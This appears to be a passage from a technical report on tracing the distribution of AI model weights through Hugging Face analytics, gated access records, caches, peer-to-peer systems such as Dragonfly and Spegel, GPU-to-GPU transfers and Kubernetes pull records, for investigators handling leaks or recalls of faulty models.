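The daily figures can show whether downloads rose after an announcement, or roughly how many there were while a faulty version was available. Hugging Face counts repeated requests by the same user, so the daily figures are inflated in the same way as the public counter.

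The export is much closer to a registry's log. It has a line for each download-related request, and the publisher can use the method and status code to separate HEAD requests from downloads and complete responses from partial ones. Each line also includes a hash of the user's ID, or of the IP address if the user wasn't logged in. The publisher can therefore count distinct users and see how often each one returned, but cannot reverse the hashes to identify them. Someone who downloads once while logged in and once while logged out is counted as two users. As in a registry's log, people who share an IP address and don't log in are counted as one.

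The columns missing from the export matter more for a trace. Without file names or byte counts, a successful GET could be for a few hundred bytes of config.json or for 40 GB of weights. A publisher can partly work around this by making test downloads from a known account and learning the pattern of lines that a full download leaves. The export also lacks a version column. If a faulty version and its replacement are in the same repository, the publisher can separate their downloads only by date, and can't identify anyone who deliberately requests the old version after the replacement is available.

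Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a separate page that shows an organisation the total bytes each of its members has downloaded and the date of their last download. The page does not show which repositories, versions or files they downloaded. Hugging Face keeps this data for 90 days.

These totals are better for ruling out a download than for proving one. If a model's weights take up 140 GB and a member's total is 3 GB, the member did not download the whole model through that account in the period covered. A total of 150 GB could mean that the member downloaded that model or several others. The figures cover only traffic through Hugging Face's delivery network, and they may rise as late data comes in. Members can also download most public models without logging in, and that traffic would probably not be included in their totals. To find out which model a member downloaded, the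 organisation has to look at the cache on that member's machine.

### What gated access adds

Developers on Hugging Face can require people to request access before downloading a model. Longpre and colleagues found that these "gated" models, which include Meta's Llama models, made up more than 3.6% of downloads.

To get a gated model, a user must log in and agree to share their username and email address. The developer can also ask for other information, such as the user's company, country or intended use. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the developer gets a report with each applicant's username, full name, email address and status, and the times of the request and decision.

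The report is the only one of these records that names people, but it lists those who were granted access, some of whom may never have downloaded a file. The names may be false, because by default the hub approves every request automatically. A developer can choose to review requests instead, as Meta does for Llama. The review can take a few days, according to Meta's download instructions page, *Hugging Face*. Users also choose their country from a list, so the country in the report is weaker evidence of location than the country in the request-level export.

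The report may omit some people who have access, and their accounts are among the first to check after a leak. Members of the organisation that publishes the model do not have to request access unless the developer turns on a further setting. Even then, the organisation's administrators and the person who created the repository can skip the request.

A developer who has both the report and the request-level export still cannot match names to hashes directly, but timing can help. If the developer approved only one person on a given morning, and a download under a new hash began two minutes later, that hash is probably theirs. This works better for gated models because every download requires a login.

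Approval to download a gated model goes to an individual account, never to an organisation, but one approved account can supply a whole organisation or its customers. Exoscale, a European cloud provider, lets customers import a gated model using one user's access token. According to Exoscale's *deploy gated model*, the service then runs from its own stored copy. The developer's report would contain one name, while the weights would be in Exoscale's storage and the people using the model could be anywhere. Withdrawing that user's access would block further downloads from the hub but leave the stored copy in place.

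### Copies that leave the hub

Hugging Face can count only the requests that reach it. One download may supply hundreds of machines through a company's cache, and people also get the same weights from other sites.

Hugging Face is not accessible in China, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). Some users there download models from ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba that keeps its own counts, and others use mirrors of Hugging Face. A mirror that forwards every request adds to Hugging Face's count, but the requests appear to come from the mirror's location. If the mirror stores the files, Hugging Face may count one download for thousands of users. In either case, the country column in a publisher's export would not reliably show where the model went.

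Many people also download versions that someone else has repackaged. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, three groups that convert models to other formats accounted for over 22% of downloads. These downloads appear in the converters' analytics, not the original developer's. A developer can find many of the converted versions through a tag that names the parent model, but uploaders can leave the tag out.

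Removing a model from the hub often leads people to upload it again. Runway, an AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 in October 2022 and deleted its repository in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues ranked models uploaded in the year starting that month, so a 2022 model could appear only if someone had uploaded it again. A repository called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" ranked second with 2.4% of downloads, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had another 1.1%. Their combined 3.5% exceeded the 2.8% of DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first. Runway's deletion therefore moved demand to accounts it did not control. A tracer can check whether such re-uploads are exact copies by comparing digests.

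Weights can also spread without a hub. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who use a torrent download the files from one another, so no central server logs every transfer. After that, Meta's list of approved researchers no longer covered everyone who had the weights.

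People who share a file by torrent can normally see the IP addresses of those they exchange pieces with, so an investigator who joins can record the addresses active at that moment. The investigator will miss anyone who finished earlier and disconnected, and a VPN (a service that relays a user's traffic) hides the user's real address.

### How researchers correct the counts

Two research projects have tried to use Hugging Face's download counts to measure how widely models have spread. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that the hub's public counters totalled 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025. The public total is about 20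 times as large, probably mainly because of repeated requests, though the two figures also cover slightly different dates and models.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading language models. Hugging Face gave them historical figures up to July 2025, and they removed days with abnormal spikes, which they defined using 2.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of a model's daily figures). For later months they recorded the public totals every day without filtering them, so part of the growth they report after July 2025 could come from the change in method. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models during these later months, but the gap of more than 400 million by March 2026 is probably too large for the missing filter to explain.

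Each correction makes the totals better for studying trends, but it can remove what a tracer is looking for:

| Correction | What it removes | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| One download per user per day | repeated requests on the same day | how often a machine restarted |
| At least 200 downloads per model | about a million little-used models | a leaked model that few people fetched |
| Only downloads within a year of upload | automated traffic to old models | continued use of an old, faulty version |
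| Only models that are still public | records of deleted repositories | every download of a withdrawn model |
| No days with abnormal spikes | bursts of automated traffic | a rush to download before a removal |

Longpre and colleagues apply the one-year limit only in some of their analyses. Re-uploading a model to a new repository restarts the one-year period, which is why copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 rank so highly among recent models.

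Size distorts comparisons too. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and developers often use small models in automated tests. To allow for this, they compare each model only with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) divides a model's downloads in its first t days by the number that the tenth most downloaded model in the same size group had at that age. Qwen3.5-4B had about 751,000 downloads after 14 days, compared with 84,000 for the tenth-placed model in its group, so its score was about 8.9. The score is a fairer measure of popularity than the raw total, but it can't be converted into a number of copies because both download counts include repeated requests.

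### Download totals in policy arguments

Lawyers and governments already cite download counts. In July 2026 an article in the National Law Review advised companies on the legal risks of American and Chinese models. It reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads, and treated this as evidence that Chinese models had become common. It also cited a US government evaluation that found downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

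The Qwen figure is consistent with the public counters. Lambert and Brand put the total at 942.1 million in March 2026, after 153.6 million downloads in February, so it would have passed a billion within weeks. But the total counts requests across a large family of models, many of them small. Two models with about two billion parameters or fewer had 382 million downloads between them by 23 May 2026. A billion downloads could come from far fewer than a billion machines, and the figure does not show how many organisations a restriction on Qwen would affect.

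Counting each user once a day can reverse a ranking. Lambert and Brand's totals put Qwen far ahead, with 325.4 million downloads by September 2025 compared with DeepSeek's 128.2 million by January 2026. In Longpre and colleagues' figures for recently uploaded models, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. The two studies cover different models and periods, which may explain some of the difference, but one would also expect this reversal if automated systems were repeatedly requesting Qwen's small models.

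The DeepSeek figure is a percentage, so its meaning depends on the baseline. Growth of nearly 1,000% means the later number was almost 11 times the earlier one, which could be a rise from one million to 11 million or from 10 million to 110 million. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it widely known, on 20 January 2025, so a baseline from early that month would be unusually low. Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of Chinese models also grew rapidly, increasing 11.9-fold between March 2025 and March 2026.

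Evidence that does not depend on downloads supports the broader claim that Chinese open-weight models are widely used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models that researchers name in their papers. Among papers that used a single family of models, Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices, and Chinese models together made up 60.5%. Companies may choose differently from researchers.

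Download counts can also fail to show that a model is widely used. Lambert and Brand looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models run by many companies. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in December 2025, was producing 27.2% of the text from OpenRouter's leading open models by January 2026, with no comparable rise in its downloads. A few hosting companies can each download a model once and serve it to a very large number of users. A regulator who wanted to restrict such a model would learn more from those companies than from the hub.

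## Following copies through caches and peer-to-peer distribution

Most of the copying in a large cluster happens after the weights have left the registry or hub. One machine downloads the model, and the other nodes get it from a local cache or from one another's disks or GPUs. The registry or hub has no record of these later transfers, so an investigator has to look for evidence on the machines that supplied or received the weights.

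### Pull-through caches

A pull-through cache is the easiest of these systems to trace, because one server handles every request. A node requests a model's manifest and layers from the cache. If the cache does not have them, it logs in to the origin with its own credentials, downloads them, stores them for later requests and passes them on. The origin's log therefore contains one download, under the cache's account and address, however many nodes receive the model. The cache's own access log records the last hop by listing the address that requested each layer.

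Amazon's registry, ECR, can act as a pull-through cache for other registries, which leaves evidence in two places. Each time ECR tries to fetch something from another registry, it issues an event. The sample event in AWS's *Amazon ECR events and EventBridge* contains the other registry's address, the repository, tag and digest, the time, and whether the fetch succeeded, but nothing about the node that made the request. That node's request is an ordinary pull from ECR, so it should be in CloudTrail. An investigator can use the event to date the model's arrival in ECR, then search CloudTrail for the accounts that pulled it afterwards. The event also links the tag to a digest, which CloudTrail's pull events may not do. But AWS sends the cache events only on a "best effort" basis, and an investigator can't search them later unless the customer had set up a rule to save them.

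Other organisations run a cache based on Distribution, an open-source registry program. Gardener, a system for managing Kubernetes clusters, uses one, and Gardener's *GEP-0043* lists its limitations. One limitation that matters for a trace is that the cache deletes each item after a fixed period, even if nodes are still using it, and fetches it again at the next request. With a period of seven days, a model in steady demand would appear in the origin's log about once a week. These repeated downloads show that something in the cluster is still requesting the model, but not that more nodes have it.

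Second, many pulls bypass the cache and go straight to the origin. The cache accepts only one set of credentials for each registry, so it cannot store private models that need different ones. It does not work with ECR, and a starting node may need some images before it can reach the cache. The cache's log and the origin's log each cover only some of the pulls, so the investigator needs both.

### Dragonfly and the 200-node example

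The peer-to-peer system Dragonfly can hide far more copies from the origin. A post from CNCF, which hosts the project, gives the example of a 130 GB model that 200 GPU nodes need. If every node downloaded it separately, the origin would send 200 × 130 GB, or 26 TB. With Dragonfly it sends about 130 GB, a cut of 99.5%, so its log can show one download when 200 copies exist. The nodes still receive 26 TB in total, but that data travels inside the cluster.

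A scheduler selects the machines each node should download from, and a seed peer fetches content from the origin. A client on every node downloads pieces of files and shares them with other nodes.

When a node needs a packaged model, its container runtime, usually containerd, handles fetching and storing the image. The runtime requests each layer from the local Dragonfly client, which queries the scheduler for machines that have it. If none do, the seed peer starts downloading the layer from the origin and passes on each piece as soon as it arrives. Nodes then exchange pieces, so one node may assemble a layer from several senders.

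For this reason, the best record of the last hop is the client log on the receiving node. Qi's *Lightweight Dragonfly deployment on Kubernetes* shows how to search it. The investigator looks for the image's name to find its task ID, then for an entry with the same ID and the words "download task succeeded".

By default, Dragonfly derives a layer's task ID from the layer's digest, according to *Dfdaemon*, Dragonfly's documentation of the client's settings. The same layer has the same ID whichever registry it came from, so one search finds all its downloads on a node. This default can also leave a gap in a registry's log. If one node has fetched a layer from registry A and another requests it from registry B, the second node can get it from the first, and registry B never sends the weights.

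The origin's log may still contain a clue to the number of nodes. By default, Dragonfly uses peer-to-peer distribution for layers but still sends manifest requests to the registry. A registry that logs both could therefore show about 200 manifest requests and a single download of the weights. That pattern is a good sign of peer-to-peer distribution. The number of manifest requests gives only a rough estimate of how many nodes took part, because a node may request the manifest more than once.

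The number of downloads from the origin is a poor guide to the number of copies, even when it is greater than one. If the scheduler cannot find a suitable peer, a client may download directly from the origin. Dragonfly's *Scheduler* gives a default limit of 200 such clients for each file, which would allow every node in the CNCF example to download directly. Dragonfly also requests large files in pieces, so one complete download may look like a series of failed ones in the origin's log. The investigator should add up the bytes for each digest before drawing a conclusion.

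Dragonfly can also download from Hugging Face and ModelScope. If a model is private or gated, one person's access token is enough to supply all 200 nodes.

Dragonfly's records last for different lengths of time:

| Record | Location | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's log | scheduler | 7 days, or less if it fills more than 20 old files of 1,024 MB |
| List of peers and what they downloaded | scheduler | 30 days, starting again whenever another peer downloads from them |
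| List of machines in the network | scheduler | 1 hour after a machine's last contact |
| Cached pieces of files | each node's disk | 30 days after last use, or less if the disk is over 90% full |

Ten days after a release, the scheduler's log of it is gone, but most nodes probably still have the pieces in their cache. The cache survives a restart of the client. It is separate from containerd's store, so a node that pulled a model through Dragonfly may have two copies on the same disk, and deleting one does not delete the other.

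Older installations may also have a central database, which belongs to an optional component called the Manager. The Manager provides a web console and runs jobs such as loading a model onto nodes in advance. Qi describes a lightweight version, now the default, that has no Manager and no database. Its only lasting state is the cached pieces and its log files, so restarting the scheduler probably erases the scheduler's lists of peers and machines.

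Dragonfly's metrics cannot fill the gap because they are running totals. Dragonfly's *Prometheus Metrics* lists one counter for requests that went through the peer-to-peer network and another for those that did not. A rise in the second counter during a release is a reason to check the origin's log for direct downloads, but neither counter identifies a model. Dragonfly can also send detailed tracing data to a separate server, where it would outlast the node, but only if operators turn this on.

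### Spegel

Spegel runs on every node and shares the layers that containerd has already stored there. It has no scheduler, seed peer or cache of its own. According to Laine's *Spegel*, each node announces the digest of every layer on its disk in a distributed hash table, a lookup table that is divided among the nodes. A node that needs a layer looks up its digest in the table to find the nodes that have a copy.

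Gardener's proposal to adopt Spegel describes how a model spreads from node to node. On node 1, containerd requests the model from the local copy of Spegel. No other node has it, so Spegel returns a 404 ("not found") error and containerd downloads the model from the registry. Spegel then announces that node 1 has those layers. When node 2 needs the same model, its copy of Spegel finds node 1 in the table, fetches the layers from there and passes them to containerd. Node 2 then announces that it has them too. A later node may get some layers from node 1 and others from node 2, so the registry needs to send the weights only once.

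Both nodes in each transfer log it. In the sample entries in Spegel's *FAQ*, each line contains the time, the repository, the layer's digest, a status code and an IP address. The node that requested the layer labels its line "mirror", and the node that supplied it labels its line "blob". The two lines have the same digest and IP address and are less than a millisecond apart. The address apparently belongs to the requesting node. If so, an investigator can learn from the supplier's log alone which node received the layer. Neither line has a byte count, so a "200" status does not prove that the whole layer arrived.

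A node can receive a private model through Spegel without having permission to pull it from the registry. Containerd does not send registry credentials to Spegel, and Spegel would have no way to check them. An investigator therefore cannot rule out a node just because its account lacked access. Deleting the model from the registry also does not stop it from spreading. RKE2's *Embedded Registry Mirror* describes a version of Kubernetes with Spegel built in, where any node can pull an image that another node has, even with no connection to an outside registry.

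Tags are a particular problem in a recall. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a model and moves the tag "v2" to a corrected version. A new node that requests "v2" may still download the faulty weights if it looks up the tag on another node that links it to the old digest. RKE2 avoids this for the tag "latest" by always checking with a registry, but not for other tags. Its documentation also warns that someone who can add images to one node could attach a trusted tag to different content, which other nodes would then accept.

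#### Using Spegel's table as an inventory

An investigator can use Spegel's table to find current copies of a known layer, but not to list everything the nodes have. Each announcement goes to the nodes whose IDs are mathematically closest to the digest, up to 20 of them by default, and a lookup goes to the same nodes. pkg.go.dev's *routing* (2025), which documents part of Spegel's code, describes functions for announcing content and for finding nodes with a particular digest, but none for listing all the digests. The caller also sets how many results a lookup returns, so a search with a low limit could miss copies.

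CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, describes a simpler way to run a lookup, using a Spegel debug page where an operator can enter an image's name and see which nodes have it. The test then downloads the image, which creates new traffic and possibly new log entries. An investigator should note the time of each test to avoid mistaking its download for someone else's.

The table can leave out real copies. It covers only containerd's store, so it omits weights on a shared volume, in Hugging Face's cache or in GPU memory. On RKE2, nodes share only images from registries that the operator has listed, and a node with no listed registries doesn't participate. Containerd can also delete a layer's compressed file after unpacking it. Spegel then can't share that layer, although the node still has the unpacked weights.

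The table may also list copies that no longer exist. Each announcement lasts ten minutes, and Spegel renews it while the layer is still there. If a node shuts down suddenly, its entries remain until they expire. In *Stale DHT Entries Cause Significant Delays After Node Scale-Down*, tripflex describes the effect on a cluster that adds and removes GPU nodes as demand changes. A new node tried to fetch an image from a removed node's address, and the pull took 1 minute 51 seconds instead of about 10 seconds. The workaround was to clear the table by restarting Spegel on every node after each removal.

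After ten minutes, or sooner with that workaround, the table contains no trace of the missing node. The node's disk and its own log may have gone with it. What remains is in the logs of other nodes:

- If the missing node got the model from another node, the supplier's log should have a "blob" line with its address.
- If it supplied the model, the receiving node should have a "mirror" line, though the investigator may have to work out the supplier from the timing.
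- If another node tried to contact it too late, that node may have logged an error like the one tripflex quotes, which includes the missing node's address.

The error is useful because nodes look for a layer only at addresses that have announced it. But the quoted entry has no digest, so the investigator would need to match it with a request made at the same time.

Anyone who wants a history of copies has to build one by looking up each digest at least every ten minutes and saving the results. Spegel's metrics can't replace these lookups because they include the number of digests that nodes are announcing, but not the digests themselves. RKE2 also disables the metrics by default.

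### Weights passed between GPUs

Some systems copy weights directly from one GPU to another, which involves no registry request and often creates no file. Runway, which published the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 repository, uses such a system for most of the models it serves. *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) describes how it works.

The first worker (a process that serves the model) downloads the weights from cloud storage and loads them into its GPU. It adds a key to Redis, a fast database, to record that it has that version. A new worker starts with an empty model of the right shape and searches Redis for a worker with matching weights. The two exchange short messages through Redis to confirm that both are running, and the new worker then receives the weights over the network that links the GPUs. If no worker responds, the new worker downloads the weights from cloud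 storage.

Runway estimates that this saves 347 TB of transfer a day. A trace based only on the storage service's log would therefore miss a large amount of copying. Any record of the last hop is in the two workers' logs. The Redis keys are a useful starting point, but Farias and Sammons warn that a key shows only that a worker had the model at some point, not that it is still running.

Matching these copies to a digest is harder than matching files. Runway identifies a version by hashing its configuration together with a checksum of the weight file. The checksum, CRC32C, catches accidental damage well, but someone could deliberately create a different file with the same checksum. The investigator needs a record that links Runway's identifier to the file's SHA-256 digest, preferably a record made when the company prepared the file.

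Runway also checks the weights after each transfer, but it hashes only 100 randomly chosen numbers from each tensor, one of the large arrays of numbers that make up a model. If two versions differed in 1% of the numbers in a single tensor, the check would miss the difference with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would be much more likely to catch a change that affected many tensors. A match is therefore good evidence that the transfer worked, but a matching digest of the full weights would be stronger evidence that two copies are identical.

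The weights in a GPU may no longer match the original file. For example, some of Runway's workers quantise a model after loading it. An early version of the system hashed the weights before this step, so the check failed when a worker received the quantised version from another GPU. Runway fixed this by hashing the weights in the form the worker serves.

NVIDIA offers a similar system to anyone who runs its hardware. According to NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, a new worker first looks for another that is already serving the model, then copies the weights from that worker's GPU. The copy is made through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory with little involvement from either operating system. Each worker that receives the weights can then supply them to others. In NVIDIA's test with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the transfer took less than 10 seconds.

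A ModelExpress server records which workers have weights available in Redis or Kubernetes. In a GPU-to-GPU transfer, the weights do not pass through this server, so its records may show which copies were available but not how many bytes moved. For workers that cannot read the server's storage, NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* documentation describes a setting that makes the server send them the model files itself. The server's network traffic would then be worth checking.

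ModelExpress gives each source an ID based on the model and on settings that affect how the weights are arranged in memory. Runway's system also separates workers by how they divide a model among GPUs. The same weights can therefore appear under several identifiers in either system, and an investigator who searches for only one may miss copies.

Some model weights pass between GPUs without ever being saved as files. In reinforcement learning, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights and sends each new version to the machines that generate text for the next round. vLLM (2026) reports sending Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, in 7.53 seconds on 48 nodes with eight GPUs each. Unless the developer saves or hashes a version, there is no digest to search for, and tracing which version each machine received depends on the training run's log. NVIDIA is also testing transfers between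 clusters that send only the changes to the weights. A second cluster could then have an up-to-date model without any recent transfer close to the model's full size.

Full GPU-to-GPU transfers depend on a fast network, so the two machines are normally in the same cluster. The investigator can therefore list the workers that started in that cluster and compare them with the reads in the storage log. A worker that served the model without a matching read must have loaded the weights from somewhere closer, such as another GPU, a local disk or main memory. Its start-up time may also help identify the source. In NVIDIA's test, DeepSeek-V4 Pro took 8 minutes to start without ModelExpress and 1 minute 44 seconds with it, although part of the reduction came from copying compiled code along with the weights.

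### Joining the logs

The first step is to find out how each node could have received the model. Containerd's hosts.toml configuration files list the sources it tries and their order. In one of Gardener's examples, a node tries Spegel first, then a pull-through cache, then Docker Hub, so the investigator would need logs from all three. These files do not cover programs that download weights themselves. The command that starts vLLM, for instance, shows whether it uses ModelExpress.

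The investigator should then save the records that will disappear soonest, starting with lookups in Spegel's table, followed by Redis keys and the logs of any nodes that the cluster may remove automatically. Dragonfly's scheduler log comes next, and the registry's log can usually wait a little longer. Stopping the cluster from removing nodes until someone has copied their logs also helps.

Each system needs a different search:

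| System | Where to find the last hop | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-through cache | the cache's access log, or CloudTrail for ECR | layer and manifest digests |
| Dragonfly | the client's log on the receiving node | the task ID that goes with the layer's digest |
| Spegel | the logs of both nodes | the layer's digest |
| Runway's system | the logs of both workers, and Redis | the version's identifier |
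| ModelExpress | the logs of both workers, and its stored list of sources | every source ID for the model |

After collecting the entries, the investigator groups them by digest and sorts each group by time. Related entries may have slightly different times because some programs log a request when it starts and others when it ends, and a 40 GB layer takes at least 32 seconds to cross a 10-gigabit connection. Clocks on different machines may also differ. A transfer logged at both ends, such as a known test pull, shows how far apart the entries usually are.

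The registry may record one public address for the whole cluster, while Spegel records internal addresses, which clusters reuse when they replace nodes. The investigator therefore needs the cluster's own record of which machine had each address at the time.

The company with the faulty customer-support model can use this method to answer a question that its registry log left open. The registry sent the 40 GB weight layer, a91e, to the cluster twice on 4 June, which could have meant two copies or one repeated download. Suppose the cluster runs Spegel, and the company has kept its nodes' logs in central storage. The combined entries for the layer, again invented, are:

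| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 09:14 | node A | "mirror" request, not found |
| 4 June, 09:14 | registry | full download to the cluster's address |
| 4 June, 09:31 | node B | "mirror" request, not found |
| 4 June, 09:31 | registry | full download to the cluster's address |
| 4 June, 10:05 | node A | "blob" request from 10.0.0.13, successful |
| 4 June, 10:05 | node C | "mirror" request, successful |
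| 18 June, 02:05 | registry | manifest request only, from the cluster's address |
| 18 June, 02:06 | node B | "blob" request from 10.0.0.14, successful |

The first four entries point to two different nodes, so the second download was not a repeat of the first. Node C then got the layer from node A without contacting the registry. On 18 June, node B supplied it to a machine at 10.0.0.14 that has no log of its own. The cluster's records show this was node D, which the company removed in July. At least four nodes therefore received the weights, twice the number of downloads in the registry's log.

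Node B requested the layer from the registry even though node A already had it, and node D's manifest request also reached the registry. A time limit may explain both requests. According to CoreWeave, containerd by default waits only 20 milliseconds for Spegel to find a peer before turning to the registry. A slow search can therefore produce a registry request even when a copy is available nearby.

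One sign of a missing hop is a transfer recorded at only one end, as in the entries for node D. The machine at the other end may be gone, or the investigator may not have collected its log. Another sign is a node that supplied a layer but has no record of receiving it. If node A's "blob" line were the company's earliest entry, the model would have had to reach node A some other way, perhaps before the log began.

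The clearest sign that the logs are incomplete is a copy with no recorded arrival. Suppose the company hashes the files on every node and finds layer a91e on node E, a fifth machine that appears in none of the logs. Someone may have loaded the model there by hand or restored it from a backup, or the node may have fetched it through a system the company did not check.

Counting can reveal such gaps before anyone knows where they are. Each node with its own copy must have received it at least once, so there should be at least as many recorded arrivals as nodes with the model. In the 200-node Dragonfly example, the investigator should find about 200 completed downloads in the clients' logs, even though the origin sent the weights only once. If there are only 180, the next step is to examine the 20 nodes with no recorded download.

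## Finding copies placed on machines in advance or offline

Some copies don't appear in any transfer log because they were on the machine's disk before it made its first request. Operators often arrange this because a large model takes minutes to download and a machine in an isolated network can't download it at all. To trace such a copy, an investigator has to examine the files on the machine and records of the disks.

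### How a copy gets there

Most of these copies began with an ordinary download, but often to a different machine and months earlier. In the table below, a disk image (different from a container image) is a template that a cloud provider uses to make new disks. A snapshot is a saved state of an existing disk, which providers can also use to make new disks.

| How the copy got there | Record of its creation | Why a later start may produce no request |
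|---|---|---|
| The node kept an earlier pull | registry, cache or peer log, until it expires | the image is already on the node |
| Someone imported a container image onto the node | perhaps only a set-up script or command history | the image is already on the node |
| The node's disk came from a disk image or snapshot | one download by the machine that built it, then the cloud provider's record of each new disk | the new disk already contains the weights |
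| The node uses a shared volume | one download to the volume, then a record of each attachment | the node reads the files from the volume |
| The node uses a Hugging Face cache in offline mode | one download from the hub, perhaps by another machine | the library does not contact the hub |
| Someone carried the weights into an isolated network | a download outside the network, and any log of media brought in | the node has no connection to the origin |

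Google Cloud's *Use secondary boot disks to preload data or container images* describes the disk-image method for GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. An operator downloads a model or container images onto a temporary machine's disk and makes a disk image from the result. GKE then gives every new node its own disk from that image, and deletes the disk when it deletes the node. For container images, Google Cloud's *GKE Disk Image Builder* automates this preparation. It pulls and unpacks the images, makes the disk image, and then deletes the temporary machine, so the address in the registry's log belongs to a machine that no longer exists. The tool saves its own log to a storage bucket, and that log may be the best record of what went into the disk image.

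Alibaba Cloud's *Use data disk snapshots to accelerate large model application startup* describes how each new node restores a snapshot when it joins the cluster. The snapshot can include both container images and model files. The example model is Qwen-7B, one of Alibaba's language models.

Many nodes can use one copy of a model on a shared volume. Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* uses such a volume to supply Google's Gemma models to GKE. Someone has to accept Gemma's licence before the first download, which records a name, but that record doesn't show which nodes later attach the volume.

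NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot software preserves a running model instead of its files. It starts a worker once, saves the worker's state to a storage volume, and restores later workers from that state. A restored worker is ready in about 10 seconds, compared with about a minute for one that downloads and loads the model. The saved state probably contains the weights as they were arranged in memory, so a search for the weight file's digest would miss them.

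To get container images into an isolated network, someone usually saves them to an archive file outside, carries the file in and imports it. RKE2 lets operators label an imported image with the name of any registry, even one that does not exist, so an image's name is poor evidence of where it came from. If the cluster shares images between nodes, an image imported on one node can also spread to the others, and only the peer-to-peer logs would show how.

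Hugging Face's library can read a cache copied from another machine, with no import step. According to Hugging Face, the library falls back on its cached files if the hub does not respond within 10 seconds, even when offline mode is off. A server with no internet connection can therefore start the model under default settings without the hub receiving a request. In offline mode, vLLM accepts the ordinary hub name of a cached model, such as "Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-FP8", as a user notes in *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, so the start command does not show whether the weights were copied from another machine or downloaded from the hub.

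### How Kubernetes pull policies affect the registry's log

When a model is in a container image, Kubernetes decides whether to contact the registry according to a setting called the pull policy. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node, applies it whenever it starts a container. Kubernetes' *Images* defines three policies, which have different effects when the image is already on the node:

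| Policy | Default for | Entry in the registry's log |
|---|---|---|
| Always | images with the tag "latest" or no tag | a manifest request at every start, but no layer requests |
| IfNotPresent | images with any other tag, or a digest | normally none |
| Never | nothing, so someone has to choose it | none |

Under the Always pull policy, the container runtime queries the registry for the digest the tag currently points to. If the node already has the whole image, the registry's log shows only a request of a few kilobytes. These requests can show when containers started, even if no weights have moved for months. But in a cluster with a cache or peer-to-peer system, the cache or a peer may answer the request before it reaches the registry.

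IfNotPresent produces much less evidence. Kubernetes advises operators to avoid "latest" in production and to specify a version or digest instead. Either choice makes IfNotPresent the default, so clusters that follow this advice may leave fewer entries in the registry's log than clusters that don't. IfNotPresent also complicates a recall, because nodes that already have the faulty image keep using it after the developer moves the tag to a corrected one.

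An investigator should look up the policy on the running workload rather than infer it from the tag, because Kubernetes sets the policy when the workload is created and does not change it later. A deployment that began with "v2" and now uses "latest" still has IfNotPresent unless somebody changed the policy by hand. Some clusters also run AlwaysPullImages, a component that forces Always on every container.

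The kubelet's counters help show how many image requests are missing from the registry's log. One of them counts requests by pull policy, by whether the image was already on the node, and by whether the kubelet had to pull it. If a cluster's counters showed 900 requests that needed no pull and 100 that did, 90% of the requests would have left nothing in the registry's log. The counters do not identify the images, so they cannot show which models the missing requests involved.

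Pull policies do not cover weights that a program downloads for itself. If vLLM fetches a model from Hugging Face after its container starts, the policy affects only the image that contains vLLM.

### The kubelet's pull records

Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has been able to record on each node which images the kubelet pulled and which credentials it used. This is for access control. Under the IfNotPresent pull policy, after one team's workload pulled a private image, another team's workload on the same node could use it without credentials. *KEP-2535* (2021), the design document for the fix, has the kubelet remember successful credentials and check any it has not seen before. The feature was experimental ("alpha") in version 1.33. According to Kubernetes, it moved to beta and was turned on by default in version 1.35, and it is still in beta in version 1.37, the current release in early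 December 2026.

The kubelet writes a short note before each pull, in a folder called "pulling". If the pull succeeds, it replaces the note with a record in a folder called "pulled", normally under /var/lib/kubelet/image_manager. If the pull fails, it just deletes the note. The record contains:

- the runtime's ID for the image
- the image's name, without its tag or digest
- the time of the record's last update
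- the name, namespace and ID of each Kubernetes Secret (an object that stores credentials) that worked, with a hash of the credentials

When 200 nodes share one address and several teams pull images, these details can show which team's credentials were used to pull a model onto a particular node. They are less useful when the image is public or the node has its own credentials that every workload may use, because the kubelet then records only that any workload on the node may use the image.

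To match a record to a list of digests, the investigator has to look up the runtime's ID for the image in the runtime's own list of images, because that ID may differ from the manifest digest in a registry's log. The record's date may also be later than the image's arrival. The kubelet updates a record when it accepts new credentials, so a record dated 3 September may describe an image that arrived in June.

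The credential check can add entries to the registry's log. If a workload presents credentials that the kubelet has not recorded, the kubelet requests the image again. The node already has the layers, so the registry receives only a manifest request. Under the Never pull policy, the kubelet makes no request, and the container fails to start. A 2025 Kubernetes article on the feature indicates that changing the password in the same Secret does not trigger a new request, but the current documentation indicates that it does. A test on the cluster in question would show which applies there.

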